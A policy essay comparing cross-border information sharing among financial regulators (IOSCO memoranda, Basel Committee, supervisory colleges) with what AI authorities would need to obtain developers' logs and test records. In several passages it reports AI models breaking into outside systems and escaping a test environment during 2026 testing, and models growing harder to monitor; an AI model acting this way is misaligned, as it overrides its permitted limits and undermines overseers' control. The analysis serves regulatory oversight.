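# Cross-border supervisory cooperation in finance as a model for sharing information about frontier AI developers

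## How financial regulators share information, and why AI regulators might copy them

In cross-border supervisory cooperation, financial regulators in different countries help each other watch firms and investigate misconduct. For example, a securities regulator may ask a counterpart abroad for the records behind a suspicious trade, or bank supervisors from several countries may meet to share information about one large bank. No global body can order a bank to disclose its records, and many of the agreements for sharing records across borders are not legally binding. Since about 2023, a few officials, company heads and researchers have suggested that governments might handle advanced artificial intelligence in a similar way.

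The financial approach is attractive largely because frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are based in a few countries but have users almost everywhere. Most have their head offices in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them) or in China, with a few elsewhere, such as Mistral in France. A company in one country can therefore build a system that someone in another misuses to harm people in a third, a problem that Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) puts near the centre of its case for international rules. A model may also cause harm without anyone misusing it. In the summer of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during testing, and some of the affected organisations never noticed.

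If one of those organisations had been a hospital in Brazil, a Brazilian regulator would want the developer's logs, test plan and internal messages about what went wrong. Brazilian law can force people and firms in Brazil to produce such records, but a Brazilian official cannot inspect an office in San Francisco or make an engineer in California testify. The regulator might fine a local subsidiary or threaten to ban the product from the Brazilian market, and the company might even cooperate voluntarily. But the regulator would still have no way to check that the company had handed over everything.

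Bank supervisors already work around their lack of oversight of AI developers by questioning the banks they supervise. After developers' models raised concerns about AI-driven attacks, the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to show how they would defend themselves, PYMNTS reports.

Compelled information means documents, records or testimony that the law requires a firm or person to give a regulator. The home authority is the regulator in the country where a company has its head office, and it is responsible for supervising the company as a whole. A host authority is a regulator in another country where the company operates or where people use its product. In the Brazilian example, the hospital that was harmed is in the host authority's country, while the home authority, if there is one, has the power to get the logs.

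### IOSCO and the Basel Committee

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), founded in 1983 and based in Madrid, is the world body of securities regulators, the agencies that police share and bond markets. Its members oversee more than 95 per cent of the world's securities markets. They are regulators such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), not governments; stock exchanges and industry bodies can join as affiliates. No treaty created IOSCO. It publishes principles for regulators and reviews how members apply them, but it cannot make law, fine a firm or overrule a member. In 2002 it produced the Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding (MMoU), a standing agreement on exchanging information for enforcement, which now has well over a hundred signatories. The Enhanced MMoU (EMMoU), added in 2017, requires signatories to hold more powers at home.

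The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for banks. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten countries founded it at the end of 1974, after the collapse of Herstatt, a German bank, left banks in other countries without money they were owed. It has 45 members, all central banks or bank supervisors, from 28 jurisdictions. Its secretariat is in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own. Under its charter, the Committee has no supranational power, so it cannot bind states or firms directly. A Basel standard, such as one on how much capital a bank must hold, has legal effect only once a member jurisdiction writes it into its own rules.

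BIS's *Strong together* gives the usual explanation for why countries follow common minimum standards that nobody can force on them. A regulator acting alone may be tempted to go easy on domestic banks to give them at least a temporary edge over foreign rivals, and common standards stop the resulting race to the bottom. Jurisdictions can still set higher standards, and some do. A government that hosts a leading AI developer faces much the same temptation, though this is an inference from banking.

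### Three instruments

Financial regulators can share confidential records with each other in several settings that are easily confused. The simplest way to distinguish them is by what the regulator is trying to find out.

Regulators use a memorandum of understanding, such as the MMoU, to get evidence for a case. Suppose a trader in Paris makes a large profit on a takeover through an account in Singapore. The French regulator (the requesting authority) writes to its counterpart in Singapore (the requested authority), explains its suspicion and asks who owns the account. The exchange covers only information relevant to that suspicion, so it does not give the French regulator a general view of the Singaporean bank.

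A bank with its head office in London and branches in thirty countries has a supervisor in every one of them, and each may assume that another is looking at the group as a whole. The home-host division resolves this by assigning duties. The Basel Committee made its first attempt at this in 1975, in a paper known as the Concordat. Roughly, the home authority supervises the whole group, and each host authority supervises what happens in its own country. This division doesn't require the authorities to exchange documents, but a host authority that relies on the home authority will soon want to know what the home authority has found.

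A supervisory college is a standing body made up of the home and host authorities of one banking group. The home authority normally chairs it. Members meet on a schedule to compare their assessments of the bank and plan joint work, whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing.

AI has no settled counterpart to any of these, so what follows is inference. A memorandum would cover the Brazilian regulator's demand for logs. One home-host question is whether an American authority should examine a developer's security, and the models it runs only in-house, on behalf of every country that depends on them. American, European, British and Japanese authorities that met each quarter to discuss one developer would form a college. One arrangement does not provide what the others do. A memorandum is little use against a danger that nobody suspects yet, because a regulator has to know enough to ask for information.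 A college might spot the danger early but still produce no evidence that a prosecutor could use in court.

### Why a memorandum without legal force can carry compelled records

The MMoU is expressly not intended to create binding obligations or override domestic law. Regulators can still use it to share records that a bank was legally compelled to produce, because each regulator compels records under its own country's law and then passes them to its foreign counterpart.

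In the Paris example, the French regulator has no power over the bank in Singapore, and the memorandum gives it none. The Singaporean regulator does have power over the bank under a Singaporean statute, so it orders the bank to produce the account file, and the bank would break Singaporean law by refusing. Once the regulator has the file, it owes a duty of secrecy, as it does for other compelled information. To send the file to Paris, it needs a legal gateway, which is a provision of Singaporean law that permits a regulator to pass confidential information to a named kind of recipient.

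The memorandum covers the remaining details: what a request must contain, what the French may do with the file, who else may see it, and on what grounds Singapore may refuse. The arrangement therefore consists of two binding domestic laws and a promise between the two regulators about how they will behave.

The example also shows how the arrangement can fail. If Singapore's regulator could use its powers only to investigate suspected breaches of Singaporean law, it could not fulfil the request, even if both regulators had signed the agreement in good faith. A blocking law, which forbids giving certain information to foreign authorities, would prevent it from sending the file even after it had gathered the information. And if it declined the request, the French regulator could complain but could not sue. Regulators keep to these agreements largely because they expect to need the same help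 later.

That motive looks weaker for AI, though this is again an inference. Securities regulators in Paris and Singapore both oversee busy markets and have cases that lead abroad. Brazil would have many questions about AI developers for the United States, which would have few to ask in return. Host countries could offer other things, such as access to their markets and early reports from hospitals and banks where a model does damage, but this would not be the like-for-like exchange that sustains cooperation among securities regulators.

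A memorandum of understanding also does little when the agencies signing it lack the legal power at home to obtain information. In April 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, announced a memorandum on joint research, standards and testing, which Microsoft counts among that year's advances. Neither institute could force a developer to hand over anything, so what they could share depended on what companies had agreed to give them.

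### Who has proposed borrowing from finance

Most people who cite financial regulation as a model for AI have meant some part of it other than these three instruments.

Two papers from 2023 drew on the ways finance puts pressure on governments. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Lewis Ho and colleagues sketched four possible international bodies. One would set standards and might check whether states met them. Its precedents include the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body against money laundering. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Robert Trager and colleagues went further, proposing an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies. Participating states would ban imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions. Neither design depends on one regulator passing a company's files to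 another.

Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee and governor of the Bank of Spain, gave the broadest endorsement in a January 2024 interview with the *Financial Times*, which Prakash (2024) reported for *Fortune* in *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation*. He thought the degree of coordination on financial stability was "really remarkable", saw nothing like it in other fields, and suggested that others might draw on the experience "to a certain extent". He said that problems such as AI and climate could not be solved without a common international agreement. He was arguing for cooperation in general, and in the quoted remarks he named no memorandum, supervisory college or other instrument that AI regulators should adopt.

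In *Managing AI in banking*, a speech that April, Hernández de Cos (2024) warned that banks' own use of AI could amplify a future banking crisis, and asked central banks and supervisors to collaborate on that risk. In March 2026, by then general manager of the BIS, Hernández de Cos (2026) credited global regulatory cooperation with making banks markedly more resilient since the financial crisis, in *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks*. The BIS hosts much of that cooperation, so he is hardly a neutral witness. The success he cites is also mainly one of common reforms, which is weak evidence of how well regulators exchange files.

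Microsoft instead invited experts to write case studies of several international institutions. Christina Parajon Skinner, a legal scholar, wrote the one on the BIS, the Basel Committee, FATF and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole. Microsoft concluded that choosing a single best analogy matters less than the functions AI needs somebody to perform. It took the function of managing emerging global risks from the FSB, and that of setting common standards and applying them consistently from both the FSB and FATF. Its full list has four functions: monitoring and managing serious risks, setting standards, building scientific consensus, and widening access to resources. Exchanging compelled information is not on the list, though it would fit under the first function.

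#### The plan for an American standards body

The financial analogy with the most political weight in 2026 is a domestic American one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded body that polices American brokers under the SEC's oversight. In April 2026, an author at Lawfare, a legal publication, proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* took up the structure in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Google's version, the Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, would have industry funding, a federal agency as supervisor, and a governing board of independent and industry representatives.

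Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, set out the best-known version of the idea on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposes a US standards body that would define frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks and update the set as models improve. Developers would at first share these models with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. It would test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, wherever it was developed. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers.

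He hopes the American effort will be a starting point for shared international standards, but he does not discuss how regulators would share information with each other. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found the same outlook among three AI company heads, including Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. All three wanted the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Amodei preferred a federal agency modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from its first day to block a release.

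The choice between the two affects cross-border cooperation. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, but the SEC oversees FINRA and signed IOSCO's MMoU, while FINRA is an IOSCO affiliate. A FINRA for AI could collect a great deal about unreleased models, yet regulators in Brussels or Tokyo might still have no American public authority to ask for that information. An agency of the kind Amodei wants could fill that role if Congress gave it a legal gateway for sharing information. Both points are inferences from how finance works, and neither man makes them.

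In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a critique of the plan, policy researchers Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the arbiter of international standards. They would reserve seats in it for allied governments and sort its output from the start into unclassified ratings, findings confidential to the developer, and classified details of what a model can do. A seat would give an ally some influence and perhaps an early view of results, but that is different from a right to ask for a particular file. The proposal also does not specify which of the three kinds of finding allied representatives could share with their own governments.

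The plan's progress has been uneven. Days after Hassabis published it, the White House was reported to be reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. A draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation later circulated within the administration and then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) found no consensus behind it, and the head of Cohere, a Canadian developer, had accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against such a body (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed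 creating their own standards body*, 2026).

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that by 28 September the three companies, which had first wanted federal oversight, were planning to set up the authority themselves. The next day the White House and the companies agreed a voluntary accord that carries no penalties and does not require anyone to publish audit results. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised part of its terms as "police yourselves". A private authority without a federal overseer would resemble FINRA without the SEC, which is the body that foreign regulators deal with under the MMoU.

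#### A Basel III for AI

The most detailed attempt to apply bank regulation to AI is *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, a conference paper by Mehta (2026). It draws on Basel III, the package of bank standards that followed the 2008 crisis, and specifically on the parts meant to catch risks building up across many banks at once. Mehta applies these to the models that developers run internally, often before any public release.

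Developers, outside testers and government evaluators would send structured reports to a national coordinator. These would cover dangerous capabilities, signs of a model escaping control, security breaches, and failures of alignment such as hidden backdoors. The coordinator would pass each report to a working group able to respond. Alongside this, every model would have a score for how much damage it could do, which Mehta calls effective compute-at-risk:

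ECAR = C × A × R

Here C is the effective computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach into other systems and users. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 marks the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the sector. A powerful model in a sealed test environment has a tiny R and would score near zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum for R above a certain level of capability. Two further measures record how many hours of expert attack the model has faced, weighted by the testers' independence and access, and how steadily it behaves under pressure. A high ECAR or unsteady behaviour would trigger tighter controls, such as network isolation or an independent audit, much as a bank must hold more capital against riskier assets. Mehta intends the numbers to be rough and treats the tester weights as placeholders.

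Among proposals that borrow from finance, Mehta's comes closest to a system in which national AI authorities share information. Each jurisdiction would have its own coordinator (he suggests the EU AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute for theirs), and mutual-recognition agreements and a common report format would link the coordinators. He says Basel follows the same pattern, which slightly overstates the similarity. Bank supervisors put Basel standards into effect mainly by writing their own rules, and mutual recognition, where one regulator accepts another's supervision in place of its own, is a separate arrangement.

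A common format would still be valuable, since two authorities can compare reports only if the reports cover the same things. It would not authorize either of them to send a report abroad, or help them obtain one that a developer did not want to share. Mehta proposes the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as the American coordinator, with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation handling technical evaluation. He acknowledges that neither has a mandate to require incident reports from AI developers, and he would begin with a voluntary pilot.

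## Getting the power to compel information for a foreign regulator

A regulator can share only information it already holds or can compel someone to hand over. In the example of the Paris trader, Singapore's promise was useful because its regulator could order the bank to produce the account file. Most of the work of joining the MMoU therefore takes place in the applicant's own country, before anyone makes a request. The applicant answers a questionnaire about its powers, attaches the statutes that grant them, and waits while other regulators check both.

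AI authorities would struggle with an equivalent questionnaire at the end of 2026. The EU, South Korea and China can demand information from AI developers, but their AI laws do not provide for doing so on behalf of a foreign authority. The American state laws rely mainly on publication and reporting, and the British government depends on developers' consent.

### The powers the MMoU requires

IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002) lists the information that every signatory must be able to obtain. The largest item is records, made at the time of the trade, that are "sufficient to reconstruct all securities and derivatives transactions", including the money that moved through bank and brokerage accounts. They must show the account holder, the amount, the time, the price, and the person and firm that handled the trade. With these records, the French regulator could compare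 the dates of the trader's purchases with the dates of the takeover talks.

The account holder's name reveals very little if the account belongs to a shell company, so a signatory must also be able to identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. It must be able to take or compel statements too, under oath where its law allows, because trading records rarely show why somebody traded.

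These powers have to reach well beyond the firms a regulator supervises. The requesting authority can name any person who may have the documents, and the requested authority can also look elsewhere for them. For AI, such powers would cover cloud companies, outside testers and business customers, who may hold evidence that the developer lacks or has deleted.

The signatory can rely on a court, a prosecutor or another agency for powers it lacks, provided the arrangement passes four tests in IOSCO's *EMMoU Frequently Asked Questions*. The other body must act quickly, keep the request confidential and help without reassessing its merits, and people affected must not be able to delay the process with repeated legal challenges. A similar arrangement could help AI safety institutes that have technical staff but no legal powers. An institute could handle requests from abroad while a consumer-protection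 or communications regulator ordered developers to provide the information, though no country has set this up for frontier AI.

### Legal conduct, foreign cases and deleted records

The power to compel a document in a domestic case is not enough. The MMoU has three further conditions that are easy to overlook.

Under paragraph 7(c), a regulator may not refuse to help because the conduct under investigation would be legal in its own country. If France bans a trading practice that Singapore allows, Singapore is still expected to produce the records. This condition would matter even more for AI, because countries have regulated it unevenly. The United States has few federal rules specific to frontier AI developers, so an American authority that could help only with conduct illegal under federal law would have to refuse many foreign requests.

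Question 5 of the questionnaire requires the applicant to show that it can help a foreign regulator "regardless of whether you have an independent interest in the matter". For example, insider dealing is illegal in both France and Singapore, but if the shares, the victims and the takeover are all French, Singapore may have no case of its own to investigate. A regulator whose powers cover only breaches of domestic law would not meet this requirement.

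Finally, question 6 covers the laws that require firms to keep the records, and for how long. A regulator cannot obtain a file that the bank has already lawfully deleted. IOSCO treats five years as the norm and expects applicants to identify the penalties for failing to keep records.

The MMoU's obligations cover only a defined set of laws, on matters such as insider dealing, market manipulation, the sale of securities and the conduct of brokers. A signatory may also refuse a request on grounds of public interest or essential national interest, or where helping would break its own law. The MMoU's structure suggests that an AI agreement would need an equally narrow list of covered matters. AI laws in some countries also restrict political speech, and without such a list a government could invoke the rule on legal conduct to seek the chat logs of its critics abroad. A list confined to security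 breaches, dangerous capabilities and false safety claims would exclude that request.

### The five powers added by the EMMoU

IOSCO had begun work on a stronger standard by 2010, and its members approved the text in 2016. The *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2016) adds five main powers, which IOSCO abbreviates as ACFIT: audit, compel, freeze, internet and telephone.

The audit power covers the working papers behind a company's accounts and related communications. The regulator must be able to get them from anyone in its jurisdiction. IOSCO's example is an advertising agency that no securities regulator supervises but whose audit papers are relevant to a foreign case.

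The power to compel concerns physical attendance. Under the older MMoU, a regulator had to be able to take or compel a statement, but it might have had no way to punish a witness who stayed away. An EMMoU signatory must be able to seek a penalty for non-attendance. It need not be able to punish a witness who attends but refuses to answer, because many countries protect people against self-incrimination.

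A regulator that cannot freeze assets for a foreign counterpart can still sign the agreement, as long as it tells the counterpart what assets it knows of and helps it use the local legal procedure to freeze them.

The internet and telephone powers cover subscriber records. A regulator can learn who held an account, how they paid, which network addresses they used, and when they called which number, but it does not get the content of communications from the telephone or internet company. The powers do cover call recordings made by firms the regulator supervises, such as a brokerage that records its dealers' calls. The regulator does not need the power to intercept calls, and providers do not have to keep records longer than they already do.

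The EMMoU also extends the older duty to reconstruct transactions so that it covers orders "whether or not executed". A trader may place thousands of orders and cancel them to mislead the market, and a record of completed trades would not show the scheme.

IOSCO said it aimed to balance the aspirational and the achievable. Regulators that lack the internet and telephone powers can sign a lower tier, and those that do not sign at all keep their rights under the MMoU. Some pairs of countries had already made stronger agreements. According to the SEC's *International Enforcement Assistance*, the agency now recommends a new bilateral memorandum only where its counterpart can offer more than the MMoU requires, and it points to its 2008 enhanced agreement with Australia.

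### How American and British law grant the power

The domestic laws behind these promises can be short. In the United States, section 21(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC investigate on behalf of a foreign securities authority and compel documents and testimony from any person or company, whether or not the SEC regulates them. The foreign authority must state that it is investigating a possible breach of its own securities laws, but the conduct need not break American law.

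The statute allows the SEC to help foreign regulators but does not require it to. When deciding, the SEC considers whether the foreign authority would give it similar help, whether helping would harm the public interest, and whether the information would stay confidential.

Britain's *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* takes a similar approach. At the request of an overseas regulator, a British regulator may use its ordinary power to require information, or appoint someone to investigate "any matter". In deciding whether to help, it may consider reciprocity, the seriousness of the case, the public interest and whether the foreign law has no close parallel in Britain. It may also ask the overseas regulator to contribute to the cost. Refusing because the foreign law has no close parallel would conflict with the MMoU's rule on legal conduct, but the Act only permits the regulator to consider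 that factor, so it can comply with the MMoU by not refusing on that ground.

Section 169A, a later addition to the Act, is a promising precedent for AI. Since 2010 it has allowed a regulator (now the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks) to gather information at the request of a foreign authority responsible for the stability of its own financial system. The request can concern a danger to that system even if no one is suspected of an offence. Many requests about AI would also concern a danger rather than a suspected offence. For example, if one developer's model escaped from a test, a foreign authority might want to know whether another developer used the same test environment, even though neither company had necessarily broken the law.

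The SEC signed its first agreements before it had the powers to carry them out. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Imperial SEC?*, it chose during the 1980s to keep negotiating memoranda and then ask Congress for those powers. One obstacle was freedom-of-information law, which might have forced the SEC to release foreign documents it had promised to keep confidential. The International Securities Enforcement Cooperation Act of 1990 protected such documents from disclosure and widened the SEC's ability to share information.

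### Which AI records would be worth compelling

No existing agreement contains an AI version of the MMoU's list of records. The list below is an inference from what securities regulators ask for, with the break-ins of summer 2026 as the test case.

**Agent logs** are the closest equivalent to transaction records. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. A useful log would show each instruction, command and network connection and when it occurred, along with the exact model version and the permissions and safeguards in force. With such logs, a regulator could trace how OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The EMMoU's treatment of unexecuted orders suggests that the logs should also include blocked attempts, since forty failed attempts to reach the internet, for example,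 are a warning sign.

A regulator would also need to know who controlled the agent, much as a securities regulator looks for the beneficial owner. It might be the developer's own staff, an outside tester, or a customer who bought access through a reseller. Account and payment records could identify them without revealing what ordinary users typed. The EMMoU sets roughly the same limit on information from telephone and internet companies.

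**Evaluation results** would let a regulator check a safety claim. A developer might announce that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, but that result depends on how many attempts the testers made, what tools they gave the model, how long they let it run, and whether its safeguards were on. The regulator would need the transcripts and the results that the developer left out of its announcement. Outside testers often hold their own copies, and a power modelled on the one for audit papers would cover those too.

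Training-run records show when a developer trained a model, how much computing power and what data it used, and which behaviour it rewarded. California's law and several others apply only above a threshold of computing power, so these records can settle whether a model is covered. They can also help investigators trace the source of an unwanted behaviour.

Large developers publish safety frameworks describing which dangerous abilities would lead them to add protections or hold a model back. Internal memos about a release would show who decided that a model had not reached such a threshold, on what evidence, and whether anyone objected. Testimony would be most useful for these decisions, since people often make them in conversation.

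Access to the model has no real equivalent in finance. A regulator can put a model back into the situation where it misbehaved and vary the conditions, which it cannot do with a trade. To recreate the situation, it needs the same version of the model and the software that surrounded it at the time. Giving a foreign regulator that access would carry security risks. The authority that receives the request could instead run the test itself and send the results, much as a securities regulator takes a statement on a counterpart's behalf.

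Existing law is weakest on requiring developers to keep these records. California's SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the unredacted information for five years, which matches the financial norm but covers only those documents. Under the EU's AI Act, a foreign developer's European representative must keep a general-purpose model's technical documentation for ten years after the model's release. The Act also requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, but only for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that legislators have moved the deadlines for many of those systems to 2027 and 2028. A developer could comply with all of these duties and still delete the logs of an internal test before a foreign regulator had heard about the test.

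### What AI laws allow in December 2026

Laws on frontier AI give governments information in three ways. They may require a developer to publish a document, which a foreign regulator can read like anyone else. They may require it to report certain events to an authority, which then holds the information that legislators chose in advance. Or they may let the authority demand whatever it needs for a particular case. A memorandum modelled on those in finance depends mostly on this last power, because a foreign request usually concerns something nobody foresaw.

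| Law or arrangement | Developers must publish or report | An authority can demand | From whom | May it do so for a foreign authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law, for comparison | Company accounts and other filings | Documents and testimony | Any person or company | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Summary of training data; serious incidents | Documents, other information and access to the model | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever based | No provision |
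| California SB 53 | Safety framework; model reports; incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing specific to the law; the attorney general has general investigative powers | Frontier AI developers, with most duties on the largest | No provision |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Registration; safety framework; incidents | Chiefly the required filings | Large frontier AI developers | No provision |
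| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Safety framework; incidents; independent audits from 2028 | Chiefly the required filings | Large frontier AI developers | No provision |
| US federal framework | Nothing compulsory | Nothing | Developers that volunteer | No provision |
| US consumer-protection law | Nothing specific to frontier AI | Documents and testimony about deceptive or unfair practices | Most companies | Yes, within limits |
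| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to frontier AI | Nothing specific; testing is by agreement | Developers that volunteer | No provision |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Risk-management results for the largest models | Documents and inspections after a complaint or suspected breach | AI businesses, including some based abroad | No provision |
| China's generative AI rules | Security assessments and algorithm filings for some services | Explanations of training data and algorithms, and technical help | Providers of services to the public in China | No provision |

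#### The EU AI Act

The EU has the strongest of these powers over American companies. The AI Act, as amended, covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission enforces the rules on these models through its AI Office.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request the documentation a developer must keep under the Act, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model if this information is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to comply with the rules, reduce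 a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July, further expanded the AI Office's role. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the office gained new investigatory powers, as well as authority over AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines.

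The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, later said that the requests had gone to providers around the world, and that their topics included security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. In September a Commission spokesperson publicly mentioned recall as a last resort. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered this a new step in connection with specific incidents.

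The break-ins then showed why the power to demand information matters. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about them, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). By late November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In early December it was still assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open that month or in January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

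The Act exempts research and the testing of models before they reach the market. Both break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over them. Others argue that a developer that lets a model escape has failed to assess its risks properly, even if the escape happened during internal research. If the exemption applies, even the strongest AI law in the world would not cover the records that foreign authorities would most want after such an incident.

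Another weakness is the quality of the answers. In an open letter in November, the Future Society and other groups argued that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Article 92 gives a legal basis for some of that work, but the only steps the Commission has made public so far are requests for information.

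For a foreign regulator, though, the main obstacle is the purpose of the Commission's powers. Article 91 serves to assess compliance with the EU's own Act, and Article 92 also covers risks to the Union. If Brazil asked for logs about a hospital in São Paulo, the Commission could demand them only if it had a European reason. It would therefore fail question 5 of the MMoU questionnaire. It might share relevant information already in its files if it had a suitable confidentiality arrangement with Brazil. The Commission, the body best able to compel American developers' records, is also their host authority rather than their home authority.

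#### The American states and federal government

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents. The law gives that office no general right to ask for the logs behind a report. The attorney general can sue over violations, including materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and can use general investigative powers to prepare a case. Those powers could be used to obtain internal records, but they are for enforcing California law.

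New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow much the same pattern and take effect in January 2027. New York adds registration, and Illinois adds annual independent audits from 2028. The auditors' working papers should record tests of a company's claims in far more detail than a published summary. A power to obtain those papers for a foreign authority would closely resemble the EMMoU's audit power, but Illinois has not enacted one.

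State laws need not rule out cooperation. Canada regulates securities by province, and the Ontario and Quebec regulators have signed the MMoU. California could in principle pass its own version of section 21(a)(2), although a state that compelled records for foreign governments could expect objections from the federal government.

The federal framework created in June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Earlier, President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial readiness, to require developers to report large training runs and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

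The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, has a power close to the SEC's. Under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, it can compel evidence for a foreign law-enforcement agency whether or not the conduct broke American law. The foreign agency must be investigating fraud, deception or practices similar to those the FTC polices. A case about an AI developer's false safety claims would fit well. A case about careless security might fit, since the FTC has treated poor data security as an unfair practice. A general inquiry into a model's dangerous abilities probably would not. These applications to AI are inferences. The Act expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

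#### The United Kingdom, South Korea and China

Britain's financial regulators can compel information for a foreign regulator, but Britain has not created an equivalent power for frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute depends on developers' agreement, so it can know a lot about a model and still be unable to answer a foreign request that the developer opposes.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and manage risks and to submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry can demand documents and inspect premises if it suspects certain breaches or receives a complaint. The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

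China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give officials technical help. The government can therefore learn a great deal about Chinese developers. Passing that information abroad is harder, because China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval.

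### What legislators would have to add

Judging by finance, the missing provision could be short, though what it would contain for AI is again an inference. It would let an authority use its information powers when a foreign AI authority stated that it was investigating a listed kind of harm or breach. It would apply even if the conduct was legal in the requested authority's country and that authority had no case of its own. As in section 169A, it could also cover a serious danger where nobody suspected an offence. The requested authority could still refuse, and a separate rule would require developers to keep agent logs and test results for a fixed period.

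The EU could add this power to those it already uses, but the United States would need to do much more. When the SEC negotiated its first memoranda in the 1980s, it could already issue subpoenas in domestic cases, so Congress only had to extend their use. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has no subpoena power for Congress to extend.

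## Making and answering a request for information

When both regulators have the necessary powers, they can handle a request under the MMoU mostly by correspondence, as with the French request about the Paris trader's account in Singapore. The MMoU sets no deadline for the reply. A slow reply is tolerable for a bank file that the law requires the bank to keep for years, but much less so for an AI log that a developer may delete within a month.

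### Writing the request

Each signatory lists a contact office for requests, so a French investigator doesn't have to work out which department in Singapore handles takeover cases. Under paragraph 8 of IOSCO's MMoU, the request must be in writing and must cover five things:

- the facts behind the investigation and the purpose of the request
- the help the regulator wants, and why it would be useful
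- anything it already knows about who holds the information, or where
- any precautions needed while collecting it
- the laws that someone may have broken.

In the trader's case, the French regulator would write that someone used an account at a named bank to buy shares just before the takeover became public. It would ask for the account-opening documents and statements, and cite the French ban on insider dealing. If the trader's adviser at the bank might tip him off, the French regulator would also warn its Singaporean counterpart.

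A standard form in Appendix C of the MMoU divides these points into about two dozen fields. Some are practical, such as the dates of earlier requests and when the regulator would like a reply. In an emergency, the French can make the request by telephone or fax, as long as they confirm it with a signed original.

The form is easiest to complete when the requesting authority already knows a lot. The French regulator can see the trades on its own market and usually knows which broker placed them. A hospital whose systems an AI agent has broken into might have only a network address and a time.

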